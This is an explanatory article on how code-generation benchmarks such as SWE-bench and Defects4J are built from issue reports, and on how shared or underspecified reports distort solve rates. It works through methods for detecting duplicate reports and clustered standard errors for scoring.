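# Duplicated and underspecified issue reports in code-generation benchmarks for language models

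## How a software project's history becomes benchmark tasks

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that a computer can grade, to measure how well language models write software. Many of these benchmarks come from the history of real software projects. The builders find a bug that a project's developers have fixed and restore the code as it stood just before the fix. A model gets the old code and the original bug report, and must write its own fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. The model's solve rate is the share of tasks whose tests it passes.

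A benchmark of this kind doesn't require anyone to invent problems, and its tasks are closer to a programmer's ordinary work than self-contained puzzles are. But the tasks are built from records that people wrote for other purposes. Sometimes several tasks are based on the same issue report, and sometimes a report leaves out something that the tests check. Either problem can distort a solve rate.

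### Issues, pull requests and tests

Much open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, is on GitHub, a website where developers store code and coordinate their work on it. Each project there has a numbered list of issues. GitHub's *About issues* describes an issue as a place to plan, discuss and track work, including bugs, feature ideas and anything else a team wants to write down. An issue report is a description of a bug or wanted feature that a user or developer files in this list, and one that describes a bug is also called a bug report.

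Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process. The author makes the changes on a separate copy of the code, opens the pull request, discusses it with collaborators (who can comment line by line), and revises it as needed. A maintainer then merges it into the project. The code change that the maintainers merged to fix a bug becomes the reference patch of a benchmark task, which some researchers call the gold patch.

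Most good pull requests also contain tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result, for instance that an addition function given 2 and 3 returns 5. Projects accumulate hundreds or thousands of tests and rerun them after changes to catch anything that has broken.

If a developer writes "fixes #24" in the description of a pull request, GitHub links the pull request to issue 24 and closes that issue once a maintainer merges the change into the project's main line of code. One pull request can name several issues this way, as in "Resolves #10, resolves #123", the example in GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*. People can also link up to ten issues to a pull request by hand.

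### From pull request to task in SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned that convention into a way of producing benchmark tasks in bulk. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect pull requests. The team downloaded 93,139 of them from 12 popular Python projects, among them the web framework Django and the algebra library SymPy.
2. Keep those that maintainers merged, that resolve at least one issue, and that change a test file. To find the issues, a script searches the title, the description and the notes attached to each saved change for a number sign and digits after a word such as "fixes", "closes" or "resolves". Any file with "test" or a similar word in its path counts as a test file. This left 11,407 candidates.
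3. Make the task description. The script fetches each issue that the pull request resolves and takes its title and body. Where there are several issues, it joins their texts end to end into one description.
4. Split the code change in two. Edits to test files supply the hidden tests, and everything else becomes the reference patch.
5. Run the tests twice on the old code, first with only the new tests added and then with the reference patch as well. A candidate survives only if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. Candidates that will not install or run drop out too.
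6. Discard candidates whose first run produced the errors that Python typically raises when a test calls a function or class that does not exist yet.

At the end 2,294 tasks remained, 850 of them from Django.

The two runs in step 5 also sort the tests for later grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether a model has solved the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that the model has not broken anything else. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test in both sets. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Its description is about 140 words long, and its codebase has nearly 400,000 lines.

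Step 6 guards against hidden tests that depend on the name of a new function. Jimenez and colleagues reason that this name is an arbitrary choice which issue reports usually leave out, so even a human developer might find such a task impossible. The filter does not catch other tests that depend on details absent from the report. For example, a test that checks the exact wording of a warning message fails on the old code like any ordinary test, so the filter does not remove it.

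The paper is also inconsistent about step 3. In two places, Jimenez and colleagues write that the description includes comments posted under the issue before work on the fix began. Elsewhere, they describe joining only titles and bodies and putting early comments in a separate field of hints that their experiments did not use. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), written after the company had worked with the SWE-bench team on the dataset, describes models as receiving only the main issue text. The discrepancy is small, but it affects what information a model receives, since a reporter would answer a maintainer's questions in the comments.

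Each task corresponds to one pull request. Its identifier combines the project's name and the pull request's number, and the task stores the issue numbers as a list. The filters check pull requests one at a time, and none of the steps above compares issue numbers across tasks.

Many later benchmarks build on this design. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists versions for Java and other programming languages, for issues with images, for new features, and for longer and harder tasks, including SWE-Bench Pro.

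### Defects4J, and writing a test in place of a fix

Defects4J is an older collection of real bugs in Java programs, and its maintainers put more manual work into each item. Version 3.0.1 holds 854 usable bugs from 17 projects. The developers fixed each bug in a single commit (one saved set of changes) whose message cites an issue in the project's tracker. At least one test must reliably fail before the fix and pass after it. The maintainers also remove by hand any code cleanup and new features that the developers included in the same commit. The dataset links each bug to its report by number and web address.

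Some studies use Defects4J without the reports. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair programs, supplies only the failing tests, so the wording of a report does not affect the result.

Kang, Yoon and Yoo (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers*, gave a model a bug report and asked it for a test that reproduces the bug. Their system, LIBRO, collects up to 50 candidate tests, inserts each into a suitable test file in the project, runs them, and ranks the ones that look promising. To succeed, a candidate must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one, because a test that passes on both has missed the bug and one that fails on both may be wrong.

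One example in the LIBRO paper is a bug in a mathematics library, listed in Defects4J as Math-63. The reporter complains that some "equals" methods treat two NaN values as equal, against the IEEE standard. (NaN, "not a number", is what a computer returns for zero divided by zero.) The report contains no code to run, but LIBRO's language model still wrote a test asserting that comparing NaN with NaN returns false. LIBRO reproduced 251 of 750 bugs with Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in July 2021.

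Kang and colleagues arrived at the 750 bugs by filtering 814 that had a report attached. They removed six because the two versions of the project had different directory structures, and 58 because the wrong report was attached. That is a fair number of errors for a hand-curated dataset, so even the link between a report and its bug needs checking.

Benchmarks grade this kind of task by running the model's test on the developers' fixed version. An unclear report can therefore lower the model's score here too, because a model that guesses wrong about the correct behaviour will write a test that the official fix fails.

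### A task in which report and test agree

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened for problems. OpenAI's accompanying post includes an example of a sound task. Its issue report concerns kernS, a SymPy function that turns text into a formula. The function crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable named "kern" before giving it a value. The report consists of the error message and the few lines of code that trigger it.

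The hidden test calls kernS on the same text and checks that the result equals the formula 2x/(x−1). An annotator rated both the report and the test 0 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, noting that the example made the error easy to reproduce and that the test used the same case as the report. The report is very short, but its length does no harm. A model can pass whether it gives the variable a starting value or rewrites the whole function, as long as the formula comes out right and nothing else breaks.

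### How reports and tasks connect

In the simplest arrangement one report leads to one fix, and the fix becomes one task. Projects do not always work that way.

Several tasks can come from one issue report. Suppose a developer fixes half of a reported problem, and a colleague fixes the rest a month later, citing the same issue. The SWE-bench procedure can turn these fixes into two tasks with the same description but different starting code and hidden tests. Defects4J allows this too, because two commits may cite one issue. A model given the first task cannot tell from the description that the tests cover only half of what the reporter asked for. *Automatic Generation of Test Cases based on Bug Reports* (2023), another attempt to have language models write tests for Defects4J bugs, found such repeated reports and used each only once to keep duplicates from biasing the results.

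Several reports can also end up behind one task. Users who hit the same bug often file it separately, and GitHub's *Using keywords in issues and pull requests* describes a marker for such duplicates. One change may also settle a few related requests at once. SWE-bench joins the texts in these cases. Kang and colleagues instead excluded every pull request tied to more than one issue when they built GHRB, a small set of recent Java bugs meant to postdate Codex's training data. They also excluded unmerged pull requests, and the two rules together cut 435 candidates to 84. Later checks left 31. Joining keeps everything the reporters wrote, while dropping these cases gives a cleaner match between text and tests but a much smaller dataset. I don't think either choice is wrong in general, but with joining, the same issue can appear alone in one task and as part of a longer text in another.

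The same task can also appear in several datasets. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, both draw on the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench. *Issue2Test* (2025) describes SWT-bench-lite, which reuses part of SWE-bench for writing tests that reproduce an issue. Sixty of the Defects4J bugs are also in JCrashPack, a collection for research on reproducing crashes. Good results on two of these datasets may therefore come partly from the same tasks.

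### Why the records look like this

People wrote these reports and pull requests for other people, who could reply. GitHub says that pull requests turn code changes "into a conversation". A reporter writes to maintainers who know the project and can ask for missing information, which they often have to do. *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (Qureshi and Jiang, 2025) cites a survey in which 74% of developers had encountered reports with missing or incomplete information. Developers type "fixes #24" to close an item on a list, not to mark out a self-contained exercise, and they split or combine their changes however suits them.

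Developers usually write the tests after the bug is reported. Kang and colleagues cite a finding that 96% of Defects4J bugs had no bug-revealing test before they were reported. Tufano, Cambronero and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, observe that developers often write such a test alongside the fix. *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios* (2025) found that developers had altered 22% of the bug-revealing tests after the report, adding information related to the bug. Whoever wrote the test could know how the fix worked and what the reviewers had agreed on. The reporter did not have this information, and neither does a model working from the report, which usually has nobody to ask. OpenAI's post describes one task whose test checks for wording that the developers settled on in a pull request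 discussion the model cannot see.

### The two defects

A shared report is an issue report that serves as the description of two or more tasks, which together form a report group. A model that misreads the report may fail several tasks in the group for the same reason, so the tasks are not separate pieces of evidence, even though a solve rate counts them that way.

An underspecified report omits something that the hidden tests require and that a reader could not reasonably infer from the code. The kernS report omits the correct output, but it is not underspecified, because anyone who looks at an algebra library can see that the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" should become the formula it spells out.

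An issue report can be shared by several tasks without being underspecified, and vice versa. Qureshi and Jiang found both problems in Defects4J. Among its 812 reports, they counted 29 groups of bugs with a common report and 47 reports that lacked relevant information.

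## Finding tasks that come from the same report

A short script can find most of the report groups in a benchmark, because each task usually carries the number of the issue it came from. But some of those numbers are wrong, and some closely related tasks have different numbers. A thorough search therefore starts by checking that each task has the right report, since every later step relies on this. It then groups the tasks by report number, follows the links between issues and pull requests, and compares the texts of the reports. Finally, a person reads the doubtful cases.

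### Checking that each report belongs to its task

Kang and colleagues found 58 wrong reports in Defects4J, about 7% of the bugs they checked. Execution checks like SWE-bench's don't expose these errors, because the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code regardless of the report's text.

Pairing a bug with the wrong report can create a false group or hide a real one. Suppose bug B is mistakenly linked to bug A's report. A script that compares report numbers will group A and B. A model would get the same text for both tasks, but the fix is to correct the link, which removes the group. If B's true report also belongs to bug C, the script will also have missed the real group of B and C.

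The obvious check is whether the commit that fixed the bug cites the same report. SZZ, a 2005 algorithm from research on the history of bugs, automates this. It searches commit messages for a report's number or for words such as "fix". It then looks for further signs of a match, for example that the developer responsible for the report also wrote the commit, or that the commit message repeats the report's description. *PR-SZZ* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) describes these checks and adds others.

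A pull request can be older than the report it fixes, which makes dates less reliable for matching the two. Bludau and Pretschner found 467 such cases among those they examined. Sometimes a developer writes the fix first and files the report afterwards.

Automatic checks of this kind will flag a report that no commit cites, or one that belongs to another developer's work. They are less likely to catch the error when someone types the number of a neighbouring issue about the same function. A person has to read the report alongside the code change to find it.

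### Grouping tasks by report number

Defects4J's query command prints stored details of every bug in a project. For the Java library Commons Lang, `defects4j query -p Lang -q "report.id,report.url,tests.trigger"` produces a table of each bug's report number, the report's web address, and the names of the tests that expose the bug. Rows with the same report number form a group, and the last column shows whether their tests have different names.

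A few details can make the count wrong. Issue numbers are unique only within a project, so the script has to compare project names as well. It also has to avoid matching empty fields to each other. Defects4J lists 26 bugs from the charting library JFreeChart, and Kang and colleagues note that only eight of them have reports. A script that treats an empty field as an issue number will put the other 18 into one false group. In SWE-bench, where a task can cite several issues, the script must compare individual numbers rather than whole lists. A task that cites issues 10 and 123 shares a report with a task that cites only issue 10, although the two lists differ.

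The 29 report groups that Qureshi and Jiang counted in Defects4J cover 66 distinct bugs, about 8% of the 812 entries, with an average of 2.3 bugs per group. Keeping one bug per report would remove 37 entries, or 4.6% of the total. At least 21 groups have exactly two bugs and none has more than ten, because two bugs in each group would account for 58 and leave only eight to distribute.

These percentages assume that the 812 are pairings of a bug with a report, so a report with three bugs counts three times. If Qureshi and Jiang meant 812 different reports, the dataset would need 849 bugs with reports (812 plus 37), but Kang and colleagues found only 814 in a slightly earlier version. Either reading gives a similar result, since 66 is 7.8% of 849.

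The wrong pairings are a bigger worry. Kang and colleagues identified 58 mismatched bugs, almost as many as the 66 bugs in groups. If many of the 58 carry a report that belongs to another bug in the dataset, some of the 29 groups may be the result of clerical errors. Qureshi and Jiang also did not measure how the groups affect a model's score, which requires a separate calculation.

### How one report gets two fixes

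The history of Commons Lang, one of the projects in Defects4J, shows how a group can arise. Apache's *LANG 607* is a bug report about the containsAny functions, which check whether a text contains any of the characters on a list. The reporter complains that these functions give false matches for supplementary characters, those outside the original 16-bit range of Unicode. Java stores each supplementary character as a pair of 16-bit units. Two different characters can have the same first unit, so code that compares single units may find a match where there isn't one.

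A developer with the username ggregory worked on the problem in two steps. First, ggregory's *Revision 922703* (2010) changed the library code and a test file. Its message cites LANG-607 and mentions only the containsAny functions. Two days later, ggregory's *Revision 923525* (2010) changed the same two files. Its message cites the same report but concerns the library's text functions in general.

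If a benchmark turned both commits into tasks, the two tasks would have the same description, but their hidden tests would have to differ, because a test that already passed after the first commit could not be a fail-to-pass test for the second. In the second task, the model would be given a complaint about containsAny and code that already included the developer's first fix for it, and the tests might well concern other functions.

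Matching report numbers would find this pair, since both commit messages contain "LANG-607". The pair may or may not be one of the 29 groups that Qureshi and Jiang counted, but it follows a common pattern in which a developer fixes the reported case, then notices that the same mistake affects more of the library.

### Following links between issues and pull requests

Matching by issue number fails when the developer leaves the number out of the commit message. The message may cite only a pull request, which may cite the issue. In a survey of 300 Java projects, Kang and colleagues linked a commit to an issue if its message contained a phrase such as "fixes #24" or mentioned a pull request that mentioned the issue.

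Bludau and Pretschner followed such links much further. They collected them from the "related items" fields of issue trackers, the cross-references that GitHub creates automatically, and the text of titles, descriptions, comments and reviews. They built a graph of these links and added indirect ones. They tried the method on 17,431 bugs from six large projects, including the web framework Angular and the data-streaming system Kafka.

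Bludau and Pretschner's method found a fixing commit for 62% of the bugs, against 43% for the best of three tools that relied on commit messages. The gap was much wider for bugs filed on GitHub (49% against 14%) than for those on Jira, the tracker that Apache projects use (61% against 56%). They suggest that GitHub's automatic links make developers less careful about putting issue numbers in commit messages. Missing issue numbers matter for benchmarks in the SWE-bench family, which come from GitHub. SWE-bench itself avoids part of the problem because its script does not rely on commit messages alone.

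Bludau and Pretschner also checked the accuracy of the links by looking up the correct fix by hand for 300 bugs. Their method found the right commit for 72% of these bugs (its recall), compared with 12% to 26% for the other tools. Of the links it proposed, 79% were correct (its precision), compared with 34% to 75% for the others. The sample left out every bug on which all the tools agreed, so these results cover the harder cases, and a typical link is probably more reliable.

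The last step of this method has to change if it is used to find tasks that share a report. Bludau and Pretschner wanted one fixing commit for each bug, so when a report had links to several pull requests, they scored each candidate on signs such as matching dates and developers and kept only the best. A search for shared reports should instead keep every merged pull request that fixes part of the reported problem. The 79% precision would not apply to that search, because the method was never tested in that form.

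Links also help identify bugs that appear under more than one number. Some projects use both Jira and GitHub, and a pull request can itself serve as a bug report. Bludau and Pretschner found an average of 144 such duplicates per project, with a maximum of 458. A script that compares only numbers would treat these as separate reports.

The main danger of using links is grouping tasks that don't belong together. People link issues for many reasons, often just because one is useful background for the other. For example, JacksonDatabind-43 is a Defects4J bug in a library that converts Java objects to and from JSON text. Its report has a one-sentence description that refers to issue 742 for the correct behaviour, but the two issues are separate problems. A script that follows every link, including those in the linked issues, can put half a project in one group. It is safer to merge tasks automatically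 only on links that mean "fixes" or "duplicate of", and to list the rest for someone to review.

### Comparing the texts of the reports

If two tasks have identical descriptions, comparing the texts will find them even if both have lost their issue numbers. Similarity measures help when the descriptions differ. One task's description may be contained in another's, where SWE-bench has joined several reports, or two users may have described the same bug in different words. In the second case the tasks come from separate reports, but a builder who wants independent tasks will want to know about them too.

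A common method compares texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If two embeddings a and b are treated as arrows, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a| |b|). The cosine is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows. The builder picks a threshold and flags every pair of texts whose cosine is above it.

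*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents look up the right parts of a codebase, pooled 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks: 500 from SWE-bench Verified, 1,632 from Multi-SWE-bench, 500 from SWE-PolyBench and 1,865 from SWE-bench Pro. To remove duplicates, it first compared repository names and issue identifiers, which left 3,981 tasks. It then computed embeddings, set the threshold at 0.90 and inspected borderline cases by hand, which left 3,100.

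| Stage | Tasks left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of four benchmarks | 4,497 | |
| After matching identifiers | 3,981 | 516 (11.5%) |
| After comparing embeddings | 3,100 | 881 (22.1%) |

Altogether the builders removed 31% of the pool. They give no breakdown by benchmark, so this figure can't be used as the duplicate rate within SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro. Pooling itself creates duplicates. If two benchmarks have no internal repeats but share 100 tasks, the combined set has 100 duplicates. The four sources all draw on GitHub projects, and the builders removed duplicates because they expected overlap.

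The 516 tasks removed in the first stage also include some with invalid identifiers, which may not have been duplicates. The builders describe the rule in two ways, once as matching issue identifiers and once as matching "issue/PR identifiers". Two tasks from one report have the same issue number but different pull request numbers, so a script that matches pull requests will find the same task in two benchmarks but miss different tasks that share a report. Only the embedding stage could then catch those.

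The 881 removals in the second stage may include false matches, because two different tasks can have a high similarity score. Many projects give reporters a template to fill in, so unrelated reports may share headings, version numbers and much of their vocabulary. The risk grows with the number of comparisons, and 3,981 tasks form about 7.9 million possible pairs. At a hypothetical rate of one unrelated pair in 10,000 scoring above 0.90, there would be nearly 800 false matches. Comparing tasks only within the same project removes most of these pairs and misses few real matches, since two tasks with a common report nearly always come from the same project.

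### What research on duplicate reports says about automatic matching

Software projects have the same problem on a larger scale, because users keep reporting bugs that someone else has already reported. Researchers have been building tools to detect these duplicates for years. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them on recent reports from Bugzilla, Jira and GitHub. The tools produce a ranked list of candidates, and a person decides which one, if any, is a match. A common measure of success is how often the matching report appears among the first ten candidates.

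By that measure, REP, a tool then about ten years old, did better than newer deep-learning systems on most projects, by 22.3% on average. REP compares the words in two reports and fields such as the affected component and version, then combines the results into a weighted score. Even the ordinary text search in Mozilla's bug tracker beat most of the research tools on one project.

The defeat of the deep-learning systems may not carry over to newer ones, because most of those tested used word embeddings such as GloVe and Word2vec, which are far older and weaker than the embeddings available in 2026. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a tool's accuracy depended substantially on the age of the reports and on which tracker they came from, and these two findings are more likely to carry over. GitHub, for example, lacks the standard fields for component and version that REP uses. Any threshold,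 including 0.90, may therefore work well for one set of projects and badly for another.

These tools were also tested on ranked lists, where a tool can do well even if the right report is fourth, because a person will find it there. A benchmark builder who automatically deletes everything above a similarity threshold needs a yes-or-no answer for every pair, with nobody checking the results. That task is harder, which is a good reason to use similarity scores to choose which reports to read rather than which to delete.

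### Reading the doubtful cases

The reader needs to compare the reports, the reference patches and the hidden tests. If the patches and tests are the same, one task has entered the collection twice. If the report is the same but the patches differ, as with LANG-607, the tasks form a report group. Two reports with different numbers may describe the same fault, and the reader can usually tell from the patches. If none of these cases applies, the reports only have similar text, and the reader can reject the match.

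Some reports are worth checking by hand even when no script has flagged them. The report for Math-26, a Defects4J bug in a mathematics library, describes two faults in the code that converts a decimal number to a fraction. The result can have the wrong sign, and it may not be in lowest terms. A report like this could easily lead to two separate fixes, so it is worth searching the project's history for another commit that fixes the other fault.

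Reading the flagged pairs will reveal false matches but not the groups that every script missed. To estimate how many were missed, a builder could adapt a manual check by Bludau and Pretschner, who drew 50 bugs at random from each project and searched for the correct fix by hand. The builder would instead draw 50 tasks at random and search the benchmark for others based on the same report. If this turns up no new groups, the scripts have probably found most of them. If it turns up five, the published count is too low.

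People also make mistakes when identifying duplicates. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on duplicates that went unrecognised for thousands of days, in discussions with up to 230 comments and 75 participants, even though the participants were developers who knew the software. It helps to have two people read the hard cases and to record the reason for each decision. The builder can then keep every task and label it with its group, so that others can check the groups and decide how to count them.

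## Estimating how shared reports change a score

Once every task has a label for its report group, anyone can work out how much the groups affect a model's score. Tasks that share a report (siblings) can change the score in four ways.

1. **Repeated counting.** A report with three tasks counts three times in the solve rate, so a model that happens to understand that report gets up to three times the credit.
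2. **Linked results.** Results within a group tend to rise and fall together, so the score is less certain than it looks.
3. **Wrong target.** The report doesn't tell the model which of several bugs the hidden tests cover. A correct answer to one task can fail because the tests belong to its sibling.
4. **Help from a sibling.** A model that can see the solution to one task has a useful example for the next.

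The evidence for these effects is uneven. Estimating the effect of repeated counting takes only arithmetic. Researchers have measured linked results among questions that share a passage, a template or a code repository, but not among those that share an issue report. They have also measured how much related tasks help a model, though not with siblings alone. The wrong-target problem is an inference from how the tasks are built. Qureshi and Jiang only counted the report groups in Defects4J, so the Defects4J figures below are calculations, not findings.

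### How linked results make a score less certain

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its builders could have collected. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically change with a different sample of the same kind. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the variance of the score is p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root.

Report groups add a term. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same group. It is 1 if they always pass or fail together and 0 if their results are unrelated. A group of m tasks contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds ρp(1 − p) to the variance of the total number solved. Adding up the groups and dividing by n² gives

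variance = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + ρ·Σm(m − 1)/n]

where the sum runs over all groups. A task with its own report is a group of one and adds nothing. If every group has the same size, the bracket becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) identifies as the classical design effect from statistics.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as p(1 − p) divided by the variance. Here, the effective sample size equals n divided by the bracketed term.

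Because m(m − 1) grows roughly with the square of m, one large group has a far larger effect than many small ones. Two cases with ρ = 1 show the difference.

The first example resembles Defects4J, with 812 tasks and a score of 36.5%, which Qureshi and Jiang got when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote bug-reproducing tests. They don't give the sizes of the 29 groups, so we assume that 21 have two tasks and eight have three, which matches the total of 66. The sum is then 21 × 2 + 8 × 6 = 90, and the bracketed term is 1 + 90/812, or about 1.11. The standard error rises from 1.69 to 1.78 percentage points, and the effective sample size is 731. A different split wouldn't change much, since even the most uneven one possible, with 28 pairs and one group of ten, gives a standard error of 1.84 points.

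In the second case, a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them share one report, and the model scores 50%. The sum is 20 × 19 = 380 and the bracket is 4.8. The standard error rises from 5.0 to about 11 points, and the effective sample size falls to about 21, even though the benchmark has 81 different reports. This happens because a fifth of the score depends on one report. If the model solves half of the other 80 tasks, it will score 60% when it solves all 20 that share the report and 40% when it solves none of them. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, describes this poorly because the likely scores cluster around two values.

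### How strongly the results are linked

A correlation of 1 is a worst case. The real value for issue reports is unknown, but measurements from other benchmarks give an idea of the range. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template appears many times with different details. For a small maths model, the correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. The paper also grouped SWE-bench Verified problems by code repository, and there the median correlation across 129 submitted systems was about 0.03.

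Sibling tasks probably fall between the two. They share a description, which two Django bugs usually don't, but their starting code and hidden tests differ more than two versions of a maths problem do. The table applies Qiu's two values to the worked cases.

| Correlation within groups | 812 tasks: standard error (points) | Effective sample size | 100 tasks: standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
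|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 812 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 1.69 | 809 | 5.3 | 90 |
| 0.74 | 1.76 | 750 | 9.8 | 26 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 731 | 11.0 | 21 |

Estimating ρ precisely isn't worth much effort for a benchmark like Defects4J, since even the worst case adds less than a tenth of a point to the standard error, but ρ matters a great deal for the second benchmark.

Real benchmarks can be more extreme than the second case. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. They estimate that these amount to about 130 independent questions, barely more than the number of rules. Automatic generation makes it easy to produce many questions from the same source.

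The effective sample size also depends on the model. Qiu found correlations mostly between 0.007 and 0.073 across the SWE-bench Verified submissions. A benchmark's builders can publish the group sizes once, but the correlation has to be estimated from each model's results.

### Clustered standard errors

In practice nobody needs to guess ρ, because the results themselves contain information about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, whenever a benchmark's questions come in related groups. The calculation begins with the ordinary standard error. For every ordered pair of tasks in the same group, it multiplies the two tasks' distances from the average score:

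clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum covers all pairs i ≠ j within groups. Pairs in which the model solves both tasks or fails both have a positive product and increase the standard error, while pairs in which it solves only one have a negative product and reduce it.

The correction for grouped questions can be too large to ignore, but its size is hard to guess in advance. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

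The method needs a fair number of groups, because with only a few, one group's results can change the estimate by more than a factor of two. In the 100-task example, suppose the model scores 50% overall. If it solves all 20 tasks in the shared group, each of the 380 pairs contributes 0.25 and the clustered error is 11 points, as before. If it solves ten of the 20, the negative products slightly outweigh the positive ones and the clustered error is 4.5 points, less than the ordinary error of 5.0.

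In one test, Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories, a method closely related to clustered standard errors. The intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one, because a single group gives no information about how much groups differ.

Qiu estimated ρ from other systems' results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought the success rate back to 94–95%, and results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. The same approach should work for report groups wherever earlier results are available task by task, as they are for SWE-bench Verified. It could also account for dependence among tasks from the same repository. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding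 Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) found that two of SWE-bench's 12 repositories supply over half of its tasks.

### Comparing two models

A shared report may matter less for judging whether one model is better than another, which is what most readers want to know. If both models fail all 20 tasks in a group, the group provides almost no information about the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and computing the clustered standard error of these differences. A group adds much uncertainty to the comparison only when one model solves most of the group's tasks and the other doesn't.

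Small score differences are often not statistically significant, even before any correction for groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared neighbouring entries among the top 30 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using a paired test that treats tasks as independent. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, and the median gap was one task. These systems are even harder to tell apart if the differences within groups are positively correlated.

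Liu and colleagues also report an "effective size" of 164 for the top ten systems. This is the number of tasks, out of 500, that at least one of the ten solved and at least one failed, so it measures how many tasks can still distinguish those systems. Unlike the effective sample size, it does not depend on whether tasks share a report.

### Counting each report once

Widening the error bars does not change the score. To remove repeated counting, an evaluator has to give each report the same weight, either by keeping only one of the tasks that share it or by averaging their results.

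*Automatic Generation of Test Cases based on Bug Reports* and *Can LLMs Demystify Bug Reports?* (Plein and Bissyandé, 2023) both used each shared Defects4J report once. The second paper's results cover 342 reports from six projects. Neither paper gives the score with the duplicates left in, so their results don't show how much removing them changed the score.

The largest change from counting each report once can be calculated. In the Defects4J example, 812 tasks become 775 reports, a loss of 37 entries. A score of 36.5% means the model solved about 296 tasks (296/812 is 36.45%). If it solved all 66 tasks that share reports, 37 successes disappear and the score falls to 259/775, or 33.42%. If it solved none of them, 37 failures disappear and the score rises to 296/775, or 38.19%. The score can therefore fall by at most about 3.0 points or rise by at most about 1.7.

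Neither extreme is likely. If the model solved half of each group on average, the new score would be about 35.8%. If it did as well on shared reports as on the others, the score would hardly change. But the top models on a benchmark are sometimes less than a point apart, so even a small shift could reorder them.

For the 100-task benchmark, the same calculation gives values from 38.3% to 61.7%. Counting by report also lowers the standard error to about 5.5 points, because the large group no longer dominates.

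Counting tasks is the right way to measure how many of the collected bugs a model can fix, since two bugs are two pieces of work even if one report describes both. Counting reports is better for measuring how often a model can turn a written report into working code. Publishing both scores is easy, and a large gap between them is a sign that a few reports have too much influence.

### When a model solves the wrong sibling

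Suppose a report describes bugs A and B, and the developers fixed A first. The second task then starts from code without A, much as in the LANG-607 example. A model that has to write a test from the report may write a good test for A, but that test counts as a failure because it passes on the starting code, where A no longer exists. A model that has to write a fix may look for A, find nothing wrong, and never discover B.

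In the first task, a thorough model might fix both bugs at once. If an existing test relies on behaviour that the developers changed later, when they fixed B, fixing both will break that test and fail the task.

These errors lower a model's score and, unlike a misread report, can make results on sibling tasks differ. If a model gives the same answer to both tasks and the answer suits only one of them, it always solves exactly one. Results within such a group are negatively correlated, which would shrink the clustered standard error even though the tasks have become worse.

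Shared reports can lower a model's Defects4J score by at most 4.6 points, or 37 tasks, which would happen if the model could solve only one task in each group. The true loss is probably much smaller, because the starting code often shows which bug remains, and a report may describe a fault general enough for one answer to cover several tasks.

A benchmark builder could measure how much shared reports lower a score by running each failed answer against the other tasks with the same report. This is simple for test-writing because Defects4J supplies the buggy and fixed code for every bug. If bugs A and B share a report, a test written for B that reproduces only A shows that the model's answer matched the report but targeted the wrong bug.

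### When one task helps with another

An experiment by Qureshi and Jiang bears on leakage between siblings. They used LIBRO, a test-writing system whose prompt includes a few examples, each pairing a bug report with the test that reproduces the bug. In their closed-book setting, the examples were always the same. In the open-book setting, they chose two new examples for each bug by searching the same dataset for similar reports with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight.

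The experimenters tried this only on altered versions of the bugs, including one in which another language model had reworded the reports. On the reworded Defects4J reports, the success rate of StarCoder, an open model for code, rose from 22.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-4o's rose from 36.3% to 45.3%. On the version in which the experimenters had instead renamed the methods involved in each bug, StarCoder's rate rose from 10.7% to 34.9% and GPT-4o's from 21.7% to 25.6%.

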